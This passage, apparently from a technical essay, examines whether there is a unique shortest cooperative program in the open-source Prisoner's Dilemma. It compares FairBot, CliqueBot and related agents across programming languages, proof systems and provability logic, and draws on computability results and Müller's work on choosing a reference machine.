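To submit FairBot_k, a designer has to choose a value of k. Small values are short to write but useless. Critch and colleagues observe that a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters, so CupodBot_k with k = 10 fails to find one and cooperates with DefectBot. With a limit that low, FairBot_k would never find a proof either, so it would always defect, like DefectBot. Critch and colleagues expect a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, to be more than enough for the proof about DefectBot in any reasonable proof language.

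The number of symbols needed to write a large k depends on the notation. A billion takes 10 decimal digits, 30 binary digits, or a billion tally marks. Python has a power operator, so `10**9` takes only 5 characters, and `9**9**9` takes 7 although the number has about 370 million decimal digits. The shortest way to write a large enough k may therefore be a power in one language and an ordinary numeral in another.

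How large k has to be depends on the proof format. Duclaux and colleagues represent a proof as a tree and count every symbol at every node, including formulas repeated from neighbouring nodes. A format that avoids this repetition would make the same argument shorter. Duclaux and colleagues don't compute how large k has to be.

Even if the threshold were known, several programs might tie for simplest. If it were 3,000, for example, all 7,000 limits from 3,000 to 9,999 would take four decimal digits. This matters less than a tie between CliqueBots, because FairBots with different limits can cooperate if both limits are large enough for the proofs. But very different limits can prevent cooperation. Suppose one FairBot has a limit of `10**9`, the other has a limit of `9**9**9`, and both search for proofs in the system of Duclaux and colleagues. That system writes a program's limit in binary when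 it names the program, so any statement about the second program has more than 1.2 billion symbols. The first program stops searching at a billion symbols, finds no proof and defects. The second therefore can't prove that the first cooperates, and also defects. A proof language that could write powers as briefly as Python might avoid this.

A designer could instead leave k out of the measurement. Duclaux and colleagues do this when they compare the syntax of programs, so that FairBots with different limits count as identical. This can select the family, but the designer still needs another way to choose k.

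With the payoffs used here, ε-grounded FairBot needs an ε above 0 and below 2/3. In decimal notation, the six values from .1 to .6 are equally short. In binary notation, one half is the shortest, and a computer can produce it with a single coin toss. To produce a probability of one tenth, it needs a procedure such as tossing four coins, reading them as a number from 0 to 15, and starting again if the number is 10 or more.

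The value of ε with the shortest code isn't necessarily a good one. When ε is one half, DefectBot earns 1.5 against ε-grounded FairBot, five times as much as when ε is one tenth. Some payoffs also rule out one half. If a cooperating player still gave up 1 but gave the other player 1.5 instead of 3, ε would have to be below 1/3, and defection would be the best reply when ε is one half. A tie in code length between suitable values is harmless, because ε-grounded FairBots with different values of ε cooperate for the same reason as two copies do.

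### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Even with the class and parameters fixed, length does not always distinguish a program that leads to cooperation from one that leads to defection. Duclaux and colleagues show this by exchanging C and D everywhere in a program, including in the statements it tries to prove. This transposition turns FairBot_k into CupodBot_k, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

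Critch and colleagues considered a symmetry argument of this kind but found a gap in it. Swapping the letters in the program does not swap them inside the proof checker, so a statement might have a short proof while its transpose has only a long one. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap with a symmetric proof system, which adds to Peano arithmetic two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The system includes this axiom in both orders. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof. The new proof has the same length because every symbol counts as one.

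Swapping the action symbols must also turn each program's name into the name of its counterpart. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each name from an expression that contains the action symbols, so that the swap turns FairBot_k's name into CupodBot_k's. If a statement referred to FairBot_k by an ordinary code number, the swap would leave the number unchanged, and the statement would still be about FairBot_k.

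The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together. More generally, if two programs play a and b against each other, their transposes play the opposites of a and b. For large k, two copies of FairBot_k both cooperate, so two copies of CupodBot_k both defect. The same argument shows that when FairBot_k plays CupodBot_k, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates for every k, because a program and its transpose must take opposite actions and FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector.

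CupodBot_k is the transpose of FairBot_k, the same program with C and D swapped, so the two are equally long under any measure that gives C and D the same length. Likewise, CooperateBot's transpose is DefectBot, and CliqueBot's is a program that defects against its own text and cooperates with everyone else. Any deterministic program that halts against itself must differ from its transpose, since otherwise it would have to play both C and D against its own copy. Choosing the shortest program therefore can't select just one unless a further condition separates programs from their transposes.

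FairBot_k and CupodBot_k would differ in length if the labels for the two actions did, but this difference would be arbitrary. FairBot_k contains C twice and D once, while CupodBot_k contains C once and D twice, so using the full words "cooperate" and "defect" would make CupodBot_k three letters shorter. Renaming affects many other comparisons of length as well.

A better reply is that the designers know the payoffs. The label C has no meaning by itself, but the payoff table shows that each player gets 2 if both play C and 0 if both play D. A description that includes this table is no longer symmetric between C and D, so it need not treat FairBot_k and CupodBot_k alike.

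To test this reply, suppose a program receives the payoff table and works out for itself which action to look for. Let `u(x,x)` be what each player gets when both play x. The program could begin with

```
a = max(C, D, key=lambda x: u(x,x))
```

and then play a if it finds a proof that the opponent plays a, and the other action if it doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a is C, so this program acts as FairBot_k, even if someone exchanges the names of the two actions. But replacing `max` with `min` turns it into a version of CupodBot_k, and the two words have the same number of letters. Including the payoffs has moved the tie from the labels to the choice between the larger payoff and the smaller one.

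The designers can easily make that choice because they prefer 2 to 0. They can first require that two copies of the program get 2 each, which excludes CupodBot_k, and then look for the shortest remaining program. So the payoffs break the tie in the Prisoner's Dilemma by narrowing the class of programs, not by making FairBot_k shorter.

The reply fails in games where the payoffs have the same symmetry as the labels. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Swapping the actions leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the payoffs are no reason to prefer one program to its transpose. Barasz and colleagues list such coordination games among their open problems and note that their programs don't show how to resolve them.

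### Why the minimum is hard to establish

To prove that a program is the shortest in its class, one has to prove that every shorter program lacks at least one of the required properties. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for this. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to defecting against DefectBot because only some programs do so.

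Whether a program cooperates with its own copy depends on its text as well as its behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, but the question is still undecidable. For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M and then returns C. This program cooperates with its copy if and only if M halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a computation halts.

If every program in the language halts, as in Tennenholtz's, a designer can check both properties by running the candidate against itself and against DefectBot. Checking that a program is never exploited can remain impossible, because it involves infinitely many opponents. Consider this program, where M is again any computation:

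```
if opp == me: return C
if M halts within len(opp) steps: return C
return D
```

The program always halts, since it simulates M for only a limited number of steps. If M runs forever, the program is a CliqueBot and no opponent can exploit it. If M halts after t steps, the program cooperates with every text of at least t characters, so DefectBot with a long enough comment can exploit it. An algorithm that could recognise unexploitable programs could therefore decide whether M halts.

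Rice's theorem also limits how far a program can ignore the way its opponent is written. If a program always halts and takes the same action against any two opponents with the same behaviour, it decides a property of its opponents' behaviour. When the opponents can be any programs, including ones that run forever, the theorem implies that it must take the same action against all of them. An always-halting conditional cooperator must therefore act differently against some programs that behave identically but are written differently.

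Particular cases can still be settled despite these results, but even those can be difficult. Duclaux and colleagues examined 78 pairings among twelve programs and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a formal system has no short contradiction. Critch and colleagues had described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues corrected this by proving that, against any given opponent, DIMCID defects once its proof limit is large enough, just as the simpler program `return D` does.

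Shorter versions of a program can also be easy to miss. The 26-character CliqueBot looks hard to shorten, but Python counts a false statement as 0 and a true one as 1, so a designer can use the comparison to pick from a list:

```
return(D,C)[opp==me]
```

This has 20 characters, so CliqueBot is shorter than the 22-character TitForTatBot. A designer who knows the trick and one who doesn't would submit different texts, and both would get 0. To check that no shorter version exists, the designers would have to consider about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of up to 19 printable characters. Most are not valid programs, but no general procedure can remove all the ones that never halt.

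The uncomputability of K_U concerns programs that print a given text, but a similar result holds for programs that reproduce a given behaviour. Teutsch and Zimand (2014), in *On approximate decidability of minimal programs*, call a program minimal if every program before it in a numbered list computes a different function. Logicians have known since the 1960s that, in any reasonable language, no algorithm can tell whether a program is minimal. Teutsch and Zimand ask whether an algorithm could do something easier, such as judging one program correctly out of every k, or producing a short list that contains a minimal program for a given function. They prove some negative results and leave open whether anything positive is possible.

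Finally, a program can be the shortest without anyone being able to prove it. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program in the same language has the same output, and gives a short argument in *Algorithmic information theory*. Let P be a program that searches the proofs of a formal system until it finds a proof that some program Q, larger than P, is elegant, then runs Q and returns its output. If P found such a proof, P would be smaller than Q and have the same output, so Q wouldn't be elegant. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that any program larger than P is elegant. The argument also works for programs that take an input, since P can pass its input to Q.

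P consists mostly of the instructions for generating the system's proofs. If the shortest program that generates them has length N, the system can't prove that any program longer than N + c is elegant, where c is the length of P's remaining instructions. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin writes these remaining instructions in a version of LISP and finds that c is 410 characters. The constant is 419 in the tutorial version of the course and 163 in the third version, which uses a terser notation.

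CliqueBot is far below this limit, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent a proof that some 20-character version is the shortest. The theorem is more likely to affect FairBot_k, which includes a proof checker. A program that generates all the proofs of the same system also includes one, so the two may well have similar lengths. Whether FairBot_k exceeds N + c could depend on how compact the rest of its code is.

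A stronger formal system wouldn't necessarily help prove that a program is the shortest. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* concludes that the value of the limit in Chaitin's theorem depends on how one encodes Turing machines, and is therefore largely accidental. It also gives counterexamples to the many accounts that treat the limit as a measure of the system's strength. The choice of language can thus affect both which program is the shortest and whether a given system can prove it.

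## The same cooperators measured in different languages

The first two people to publish a CliqueBot used different languages. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote the program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory. The two texts could never match, even if each were the shortest CliqueBot in its own language. Changing the language can also make a different kind of cooperator the shortest.

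The length of a cooperator depends mainly on a few operations. CliqueBot compares two texts, ε-grounded FairBot makes a random choice and runs the opponent, and FairBot_k searches for a proof. If a language provides one of these operations, a program can call it with a single word, but otherwise the programmer has to write the code for it.

### Two invented languages

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Languages A and B each have eight tokens, so each token takes 3 bits. The languages share seven tokens: `if`, `run`, `coin`, `opp`, `self`, `C` and `D`. The eighth is `equal` in A and `prove` in B.

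The token `if` comes before a test, then what to do if the test succeeds, then what to do if it fails. The test `coin` succeeds half the time. `run opp self` gives the action that the opponent's program outputs when it receives this program's text. `equal opp self` succeeds if the two texts are identical, and `prove opp self` succeeds if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program. The limit k on the length of the proof is left aside here, as if the language fixed it. The three cooperators are then

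```
CliqueBot:            if equal opp self C D
ε-grounded FairBot:   if coin C run opp self
FairBot_k:            if prove opp self C D
```

CliqueBot and FairBot_k each have six tokens, or 18 bits, in a language that contains all the tokens they use. Suppose a programmer can write a missing operation in machine code, using 60 bits for text comparison or 2,000 bits for proof search. Language A lacks proof search, so FairBot_k takes five tokens plus the machine code, or 15 + 2,000 = 2,015 bits. In language B, which lacks text comparison, CliqueBot takes 15 + 60 = 75 bits.

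| Program | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 18 | 75 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 18 | 18 |
| FairBot_k | 2,015 | 18 |

CliqueBot is 1,997 bits shorter than FairBot_k in language A but 57 bits longer in language B. Each row of the table describes a design, and the program text for that design differs between the languages, so the CliqueBot written in A would not match the one written in B.

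These results are consistent with the invariance theorem. The theorem concerns programs that print a text, but its proof also works for programs that take an input, because an interpreter can pass the input on. An interpreter for A written in B needs a routine for comparing texts, and one for B written in A needs a proof search. Suppose the interpreters are 57 and 1,997 bits long, the smallest lengths that fit the table. The gap condition then guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap is greater than 2,054 bits. The gap in language A is 57 bits short of that. In language B, FairBot_k is shorter by 57 bits, which is the largest reversal the theorem allows for interpreters of these lengths.

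Even a single language may not have a unique shortest program. In language A, CliqueBot ties with ε-grounded FairBot. If one designer submits each, CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, while ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whenever the coin test succeeds. The expected payoffs are 1.5 for CliqueBot and −0.5 for ε-grounded FairBot. CliqueBot also ties with another version of itself, since `equal self opp` is as long as `equal opp self`, and the two versions defect against each other. The tie in language B matters less, because ε-grounded FairBot and the FairBot without a limit cooperate with each other, so designers who chose differently could still get 2 each.

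ε-grounded FairBot is among the shortest of the three in both languages, which might seem to make it the natural choice. But it has this position only because both languages contain `coin` and `run`. In a language without randomness, nobody could write it at all. A language with both `equal` and `prove` would have nine tokens, too many for 3 bits. At 4 bits per token, all three programs would take 24 bits, and length wouldn't distinguish them.

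Both languages also allow a shorter conditional cooperator. If the token `C` can serve as the text of CooperateBot, then `run opp C` is TitForTatBot, which takes 9 bits. As in Python, the designers would need another requirement to exclude it.

### A language with proof search built in

The small language that Duclaux and colleagues define in Lean resembles the nine-token language. Proof search, simulation of the opponent and literal equality of programs are all basic operations. But it has no coin, so its programs are deterministic and it can't express ε-grounded FairBot.

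A program in this language is a tree. The operation `search` has four parts: a limit k, a statement to prove, a program to follow if the search succeeds, and a program to follow if it fails. The program `const C` always cooperates. The statement `plays p q a` means that program p plays action a against program q, and `eq` tests for literal equality.

Duclaux and colleagues compare two programs by counting the changes needed to turn one syntax tree into the other. Their trees have a node for each operation, each action and each program mentioned by name, but none for the limit k. Counting these nodes also gives a measure of a program's size. CliqueBot has eight nodes: one each for `search`, `eq`, `opp` and `self`, and two each for `const C` and `const D`, which both consist of an operation and an action. FairBot_k has nine because it replaces `eq` with `plays`, which also names an action.

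| Program | Nodes |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 |
| CliqueBot | 8 |
| FairBot_k | 9 |
| CupodBot_k | 9 |
| CIMCIC | 14 |
| PrudentBot with a limit | 16 |

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Like FairBot_k, it cooperates with a copy of itself for large k, and no opponent can exploit it. It needs five more nodes than FairBot_k because the statement it tries to prove describes both players' actions and joins them with an implication.

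CliqueBot is one node smaller than FairBot_k because `plays` can describe defection as well as cooperation. If the language instead had an operation meaning "p cooperates with q", FairBot_k would also have eight nodes.

Leaving k out of the count also causes a problem for CliqueBot. In Python, CliqueBot compares two texts directly and needs no limit. In the Lean language, it searches for a proof that the two programs are the same, so it needs a limit, as FairBot_k does. FairBots with different limits can still cooperate, but two CliqueBots with different limits are different programs, so they defect against each other even though they have the same tree. Designers who agreed on the smallest tree would therefore still have infinitely many CliqueBots to choose from, no two of which cooperate.

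Counting each named program as one node also distorts the measurement. Duclaux and colleagues define DupocTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that the opponent is literally FairBot_k and cooperates otherwise. It has eight nodes, fewer than FairBot_k itself, but would have 16 if its tree had to contain FairBot_k in full. The counting rule has the same effect as a library that supplies FairBot_k's source to any program that names it.

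The count for PrudentBot assumes that it runs one search inside another:

```
search k (plays opp self C)
    (search k (plays opp DefectBot D) (const C) (const D))
    (const D)
```

We know exactly how long this program is, but not whether it cooperates with its own copy and so belongs on the list of cooperators. Barasz and colleagues could prove that their PrudentBot cooperates with its copy because it runs its second search in a stronger formal system, but the version with a limit has only one system. Duclaux and colleagues show that the result depends on the same open question about proof lengths as their nine undecided pairings. Two copies cooperate if the necessary proof fits within the limit, and both defect otherwise.

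The same language also offers a second measure. To make statements about programs inside arithmetic, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a code number, which they build up by combining pairs of numbers into one:

⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)² + y.

Ranking programs by code number favours shallow trees and small limits, including limits too small for FairBot_k to find any proof. Each pairing roughly squares a number, which doubles its digits, so operations deep inside a tree add much more to the code number than operations near the top. The limit k passes through two pairings, so a limit of a billion, which has 30 binary digits, gives the whole program a code number of at least 120 binary digits. The number of nodes doesn't depend on the limit.

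### Provability logic

Barasz and colleagues describe their modal agents in a language with far fewer symbols. In provability logic, □ in front of a statement means that Peano arithmetic proves it. A formula gives the condition under which the agent cooperates, with p standing for the statement that the opponent cooperates with the agent. Each p must be within the scope of a □, because a modal agent can act only on what it can prove about its opponent.

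FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent cooperates, so its formula is □p. CooperateBot is ⊤, the formula that is always true, and DefectBot is ⊥, the formula that is always false. The formula for PrudentBot is

□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q),

where q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The part ¬□⊥ says that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Assuming this inside the second proof has the same effect as searching in a stronger system. The formula has 10 symbols, and a reader also needs to know what DefectBot is.

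FairBot is the shortest conditional cooperator in this language. A formula that doesn't refer to the opponent has the same truth value against every opponent, so the agent always takes the same action. A formula that does refer to the opponent needs at least two symbols, one □ and one variable. FairBot's formula, □p, is the only one of that length that doesn't refer to a third agent. JustBot also has two symbols if a variable can stand for "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", but a full description of JustBot would also have to include FairBot's formula.

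In this language, designers don't need to search through shorter programs or break ties, but they can't express CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because its action depends on how the opponent's code is written. The invariance theorem doesn't bound the difference in shortest program length between this language and Python, because it requires languages that can simulate all others.

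FairBot and its transpose both have nine nodes in the Lean language, but they also differ in length in provability logic. The transpose is the version of CupodBot without a limit, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Its formula, ¬□¬p, has four symbols, while FairBot's, □p, has two. The difference arises because provability logic has no separate symbols for the two actions and represents cooperation as truth. If the formula instead gave the condition for defecting, and p meant that the opponent defects, CupodBot would be □p and FairBot would be ¬□¬p. Barasz and colleagues similarly explain why two FairBots cooperate, when mutual defection looks equally consistent, by the agents' positive criterion for action, meaning that they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

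A formula can also be measured by how deeply its □ symbols are nested. According to the opening post of the forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?*, several people had published definitions that looked different but were logically equivalent to FairBot. The post's question is whether there is only one agent that refers to no other agents, cooperates with its own copies and can't be exploited.

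A reply shows that the answer is yes if no □ is nested inside another. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, such an agent can face only three situations: there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, a proof that the opponent defects, or neither. The agent must defect when there is a proof of defection, since otherwise DefectBot could exploit it. It must also defect when there is no proof either way, because some opponents defect without Peano arithmetic being able to prove it. So it can cooperate only when there is a proof of cooperation. One remaining variant also requires Peano arithmetic to be consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so this variant never finds a proof that its copy cooperates and therefore defects, which leaves only FairBot.

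Deeper nesting allows other agents, such as □□p, which cooperates if there is a proof that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. This agent can't be exploited, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot. FairBot is still the shortest, since □p has two symbols and □□p has three.

The symbol □ is short because the logic treats proof search as a basic operation. This is less of an idealization between two modal agents, because their moves can be computed without searching through proofs in Peano arithmetic. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this efficiently for any two such agents, using a standard method for evaluating modal formulas. But the method requires both agents' formulas, so FairBot would still need a general prover against an arbitrary Python program.

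Another contributor to the same discussion proposes replacing the formulas with short programs in a language like Lisp, with a built-in function `prove`. The function must halt on every input and return "false" for any expression that evaluates to false. A function that always returns "false" meets both conditions, but FairBot would defect against everyone, including itself, if it used that function. FairBot's program would be equally short with a weak prover or a strong one, but it would cooperate only with the strong one built in.

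### The size of a proof search

In a language without a prover, FairBot_k has to include one. A competition to build small Turing machines gives some evidence about how large the prover would be. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. At each step, its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Programmers measure the size of a Turing machine by its number of states.

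BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists machines that go through all the proofs in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and halt if they find a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, these machines run forever, but ZF can't prove that they do, because it would then prove its own consistency. Their builders want to know how small a machine can be when ZF can't determine whether it halts. The machines' sizes also give a rough idea of how large a proof-searching program is.

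Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first entry, which has 7,910 states, in 2016. In August 2025 the record was 432 states. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four new machines lowered it to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. The builders of two of them used ChatGPT. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 372-state machine for Peano arithmetic by putting weaker axioms into the 432-state machine. ZF is the stronger theory, so in this competition a machine that works for ZF also works for Peano arithmetic, and 215 is now the record for both.

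Converting these numbers to bits makes them easier to compare with program lengths. The machines use two symbols, so a machine with 215 states needs 430 instructions. Each instruction takes 1 bit for the symbol to write, 1 for the direction and 8 for the next state, which makes 4,300 bits. The same calculation gives the following sizes.

| Machine | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016 | 7,910 | 237,300 |
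| Record for ZF, August 2025 | 432 | 9,504 |
| House's machine for Peano arithmetic, February 2026 | 372 | 8,184 |
| Record for ZF, October 2026 | 215 | 4,300 |

A Turing machine that compares two texts can be much smaller. Suppose the tape contains the opponent's text, a marker and the program's own text, with both texts in binary. The machine crosses off a symbol in one text, stores it in its state while moving past the marker, checks it against the next symbol in the other text and goes back for another. Eight states are enough if the machine uses five symbols (0, 1, the marker, a cross and a blank), which gives 40 instructions. Each instruction takes 3 bits for the symbol, 1 for the direction and 4 for the next state or the final answer, so the machine takes 320 bits. On Turing machines, the known proof searches are therefore more than 13 times as long as a CliqueBot that finds its own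 text on the tape.

The sizes in the list are only a rough guide, because the machines aren't FairBots. A FairBot also has to stop at the limit k and construct the statement that its opponent cooperates, which requires a description inside the formal system of how programs run. A machine that only searches for contradictions can use any axioms that are consistent exactly when ZF is. In an exchange about these results, Ligocki and House explain that the machines from 1,919 states down to 432 omit one of the axioms of ZF for this reason. A FairBot has less freedom in choosing its axioms, because they have to prove enough about its opponents. Ligocki and House also point out that the 7,910-state machine tests a different mathematical statement, which Harvey Friedman connected to the consistency of a stronger theory, instead of searching directly for contradictions.

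The sizes are also upper bounds, and the latest ones fell by half in less than two weeks. Errors are easy to make in such small machines, as Ligocki warned before the October records, but the three smallest machines now have computer-checked proofs. It is unclear how much further the sizes can fall. The smallest number of states at which ZF can no longer settle how long halting machines can run is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20, and at most 10 for Peano arithmetic. A machine with 10 states takes 120 bits, fewer than the machine that compares texts. But a machine doesn't have to search for proofs to behave in a way that Peano arithmetic can't predict, so even if the conjecture is true, there may be no short FairBot.

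In ordinary languages, the programmer's effort also matters. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements ε-grounded FairBot as a five-line Python class that needs only a random number and a call to the opponent. Its author says that proving how an arbitrary program behaves is "certainly out of my skill set". A designer without that skill would probably never consider FairBot_k, however short it was.

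### Counting states and transitions in repeated games

Game theorists met a similar problem in repeated games, where the measure of complexity determines whether players cooperate at all. Each player chooses a finite automaton to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. An automaton has a fixed set of states, each with an action to play, and it moves between states based on the opponent's actions, without seeing the opponent's design. In the simplest version, each player wants the highest average payoff and, between automata with the same payoff, prefers the less complex one.

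*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) measures complexity by the number of states. This rules out some familiar ways of cooperating. Tit for tat, for example, has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Against tit for tat, an automaton that always cooperates earns the same 2 per round with only one state, so a player would switch to it. The opponent could then defect in every round and earn 3.

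Cooperation can survive if the players use the state that they need for punishment. The following automaton starts in state 1.

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | stay in 1 | move to 2 |
| 2 | C | stay in 2 | move to 1 |

Two copies of this automaton both defect in the first round and then cooperate forever, so their long-run average is 2. A player who switches to a one-state automaton earns less. Always cooperating earns −1 per round, because the opponent never leaves state 1. Always defecting earns 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. No automaton of any size earns more than 2, so the pair is an equilibrium.

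Abreu and Rubinstein prove that the two automata in an equilibrium have the same number of states. They also show that the players' actions in equilibrium correspond one to one, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players either match in every round or differ in every round. These conditions remove many equilibria of the ordinary repeated game but still allow full cooperation in the long run.

*Repeated Games, Finite Automata, and Complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) also counts the transitions between states. The automaton in the table has four, because in each of its two states the next state depends on the opponent's action. Suppose one player replaces it with an automaton that defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. The new automaton also has two states, but only one transition from each. Against the original automaton, it plays the same actions and earns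 the same payoff as the original would. Switching gains the player nothing under Abreu and Rubinstein's measure, but under Banks and Sundaram's it saves two transitions, so the player will switch.

Once one player stops watching the opponent, the opponent can defect without punishment. Banks and Sundaram prove that, when players choose the simpler of two automata with equal payoffs, in equilibrium they must play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect in every round. Only the measure of complexity has changed; the payoffs and the available automata are the same as before.

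Program games differ because each program can read the other's source, so the opponent can see if a player removes a check. Only some programs respond to the removal, though. Suppose the players again care first about payoffs and then about length. Against FairBot_k with a large enough k, CooperateBot earns the same 2 as another FairBot_k, and it is shorter in Python, the two invented languages, Lean and provability logic. A player would switch to CooperateBot, so two copies of FairBot_k would no longer be in equilibrium. Two copies of CliqueBot would still be, because a program with any other text earns at most 0 against CliqueBot, however short it is.

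The same argument applies to each of the 141 trillion CliqueBots with a ten-letter comment, because if a player deletes the comment to shorten the program, its text no longer matches the opponent's. Penalizing length therefore doesn't lead players to the shortest CliqueBot. They would still have to agree to look for it and to measure length in the same language.

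## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

A universal machine with a one-bit code for FairBot_k's text looks contrived, and a designer would like a reason to ignore it. Some researchers have looked for a test that separates natural machines from contrived ones. Others have argued that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data or enough shared knowledge. Most of this work is about sequence prediction, but designers who want the simplest cooperator face the same choice.

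### Machines that imitate each other at random

Müller's test compares the lengths of the programs that machines need to imitate one another. The machine that stores a million random bits can imitate a natural machine with a much shorter program than the natural machine needs to imitate it, so Müller wanted to give less weight to machines that are hard to imitate. Each universal machine U would get a weight μ(U), with the weights adding up to 1, and a string's complexity would come from a weighted average over all the machines.

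The quantity to average is algorithmic probability. P_U(s) is the probability that U outputs s when coin tosses supply the bits of its program. A program of n bits that outputs s contributes 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs contribute most. If s is the string of a million random bits, P_U(s) is at least 1/2 on the machine that stores it, and about 1 in 2 to the power of a million on the natural machine. The average is

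P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s),

where the sum runs over all universal machines, and the complexity of s would be −log₂ P(s).

To find the weights, Müller defines a random walk through the universal machines. Once a machine U has read the bit 1, it responds to any further input y as U responds to 1y, so we can treat it as a new machine. Reading a 0 likewise produces a new machine, and at least one of the two is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides which the walk moves to; otherwise, it moves to the universal one. The weight μ(U) would be the share of time that the walk spends at U in the long run.

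This walk quickly leaves machines with stored texts. The machine V constructed earlier outputs four cooperators on the inputs 0, 10, 110 and 1110, and runs U after 1111. Reading a 0 would turn V into a machine that isn't universal, so the walk must read four 1s, which takes it to U. Returning from U to V would take a particular sequence of coin tosses long enough to describe all four texts.

But Müller proved that the walk through all universal machines has no long-run shares that could serve as weights. The proof constructs a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If a block is all zeros, M₁ runs a fixed universal machine U on everything after that block. If no block is all zeros, it outputs a 1 for each complete block. For example, it splits 101101 into 1, 01 and 101, and outputs 111.

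Let Mᵢ be the machine that M₁ becomes after i − 1 blocks that each contain a 1. The next block has i bits. If they are all zeros, Mᵢ turns into U, so Mᵢ is universal. Any other block turns it into Mᵢ₊₁, which happens with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The walk therefore follows the path M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on forever with probability

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … = 0.2887…

The machines on this path are all different, because on the empty input Mᵢ outputs i − 1 ones. So with at least this probability, the walk leaves M₁ and never returns. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, the theory of Markov chains implies that its share of time at every machine falls to zero, and weights of zero can't add up to 1. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because it mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself. The walk leaves machines that store texts, but it can stay forever among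 machines like M₁, which are contrived in another way.

Weights do exist for some restricted sets of machines. Müller's example uses a fixed string u as a reset signal. Whenever u appears in the input, the machine ignores everything up to that point and continues as one particular machine, the same one for the whole set. From anywhere in the set, the next tosses spell u with probability at least 2^(−length of u), so the walk keeps returning to that machine. If u has 10 bits, that machine's weight is at least 1/1,024.

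These weights depend on u and on the machine that follows a reset, and Müller's method doesn't determine either. The reset also makes programs longer, because a program can't use u for any other purpose. If u is 11, the number of N-bit strings that avoid it grows only as 1.618ᴺ, so the machine needs programs of about 1.44n bits to produce all 2ⁿ texts of n bits. The difference in program length from an ordinary machine grows with n, so the invariance theorem, which holds within the set, doesn't extend to ordinary programming languages.

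Even in a set where the weights exist, contrived machines need not have lower weights than natural ones. Müller proves that if D can imitate C using b extra bits, D's weight is at most 2ᵇ times C's. This bound allows a machine that stores a text and imitates a natural machine using one extra bit to have up to twice the natural machine's weight.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof shows more clearly why the method fails. Let σ be a computable rule that renames every string, using each string exactly once as a name, such as the rule that swaps 0s and 1s. For any machine C, there is a renamed machine that outputs σ(x) whenever C outputs x. If C imitates D after reading some string, the renamed C imitates the renamed D after reading the same string. A random walk through the renamed machines therefore has the same probabilities as the original walk.

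Suppose a set of machines has long-run weights and contains the renamed version of each of its members. Müller proves that each machine then has the same weight as its renamed version, and each string has the same probability as its new name. If the renaming swaps 0 and 1, 10111 and 01000 are equally probable. The set of all universal machines contains every renamed version of its members, and combinations of renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. Infinitely many strings would then have the same probability, so that probability would have to be zero. This proves again that the weights don't exist for the full set.

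Restricting the set of machines doesn't remove the ambiguity. Müller shows that if a set has long-run weights, then so does the set of renamed machines, and each renamed machine has the same weight as its original. Suppose a renaming swaps the texts of CliqueBot and FairBot_k and leaves all other strings unchanged. Then for any set in which CliqueBot is more probable than FairBot_k, FairBot_k is more probable by the same margin in the renamed set. Swapping C and D in every program is another such renaming.

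To measure the complexity of the state of a gas, a physicist first has to write the state as a string, and could list either the positions or the speeds first. Any two such encodings differ by a renaming, so the same state can have different complexities. Müller therefore expects this problem to arise in every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine, and writes that "we think that all those attempts must fail".

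The theorems cover only one random walk, but their reasoning extends to any test that relies only on which machines imitate which others and the strings they use to do so. Renaming preserves these facts, so no such test can rank U above its renamed version or determine whether CliqueBot is simpler than FairBot_k. A test could still use other information, such as the number of parts needed to build each machine, since the renamed version of U may need extra parts to exchange the two texts.

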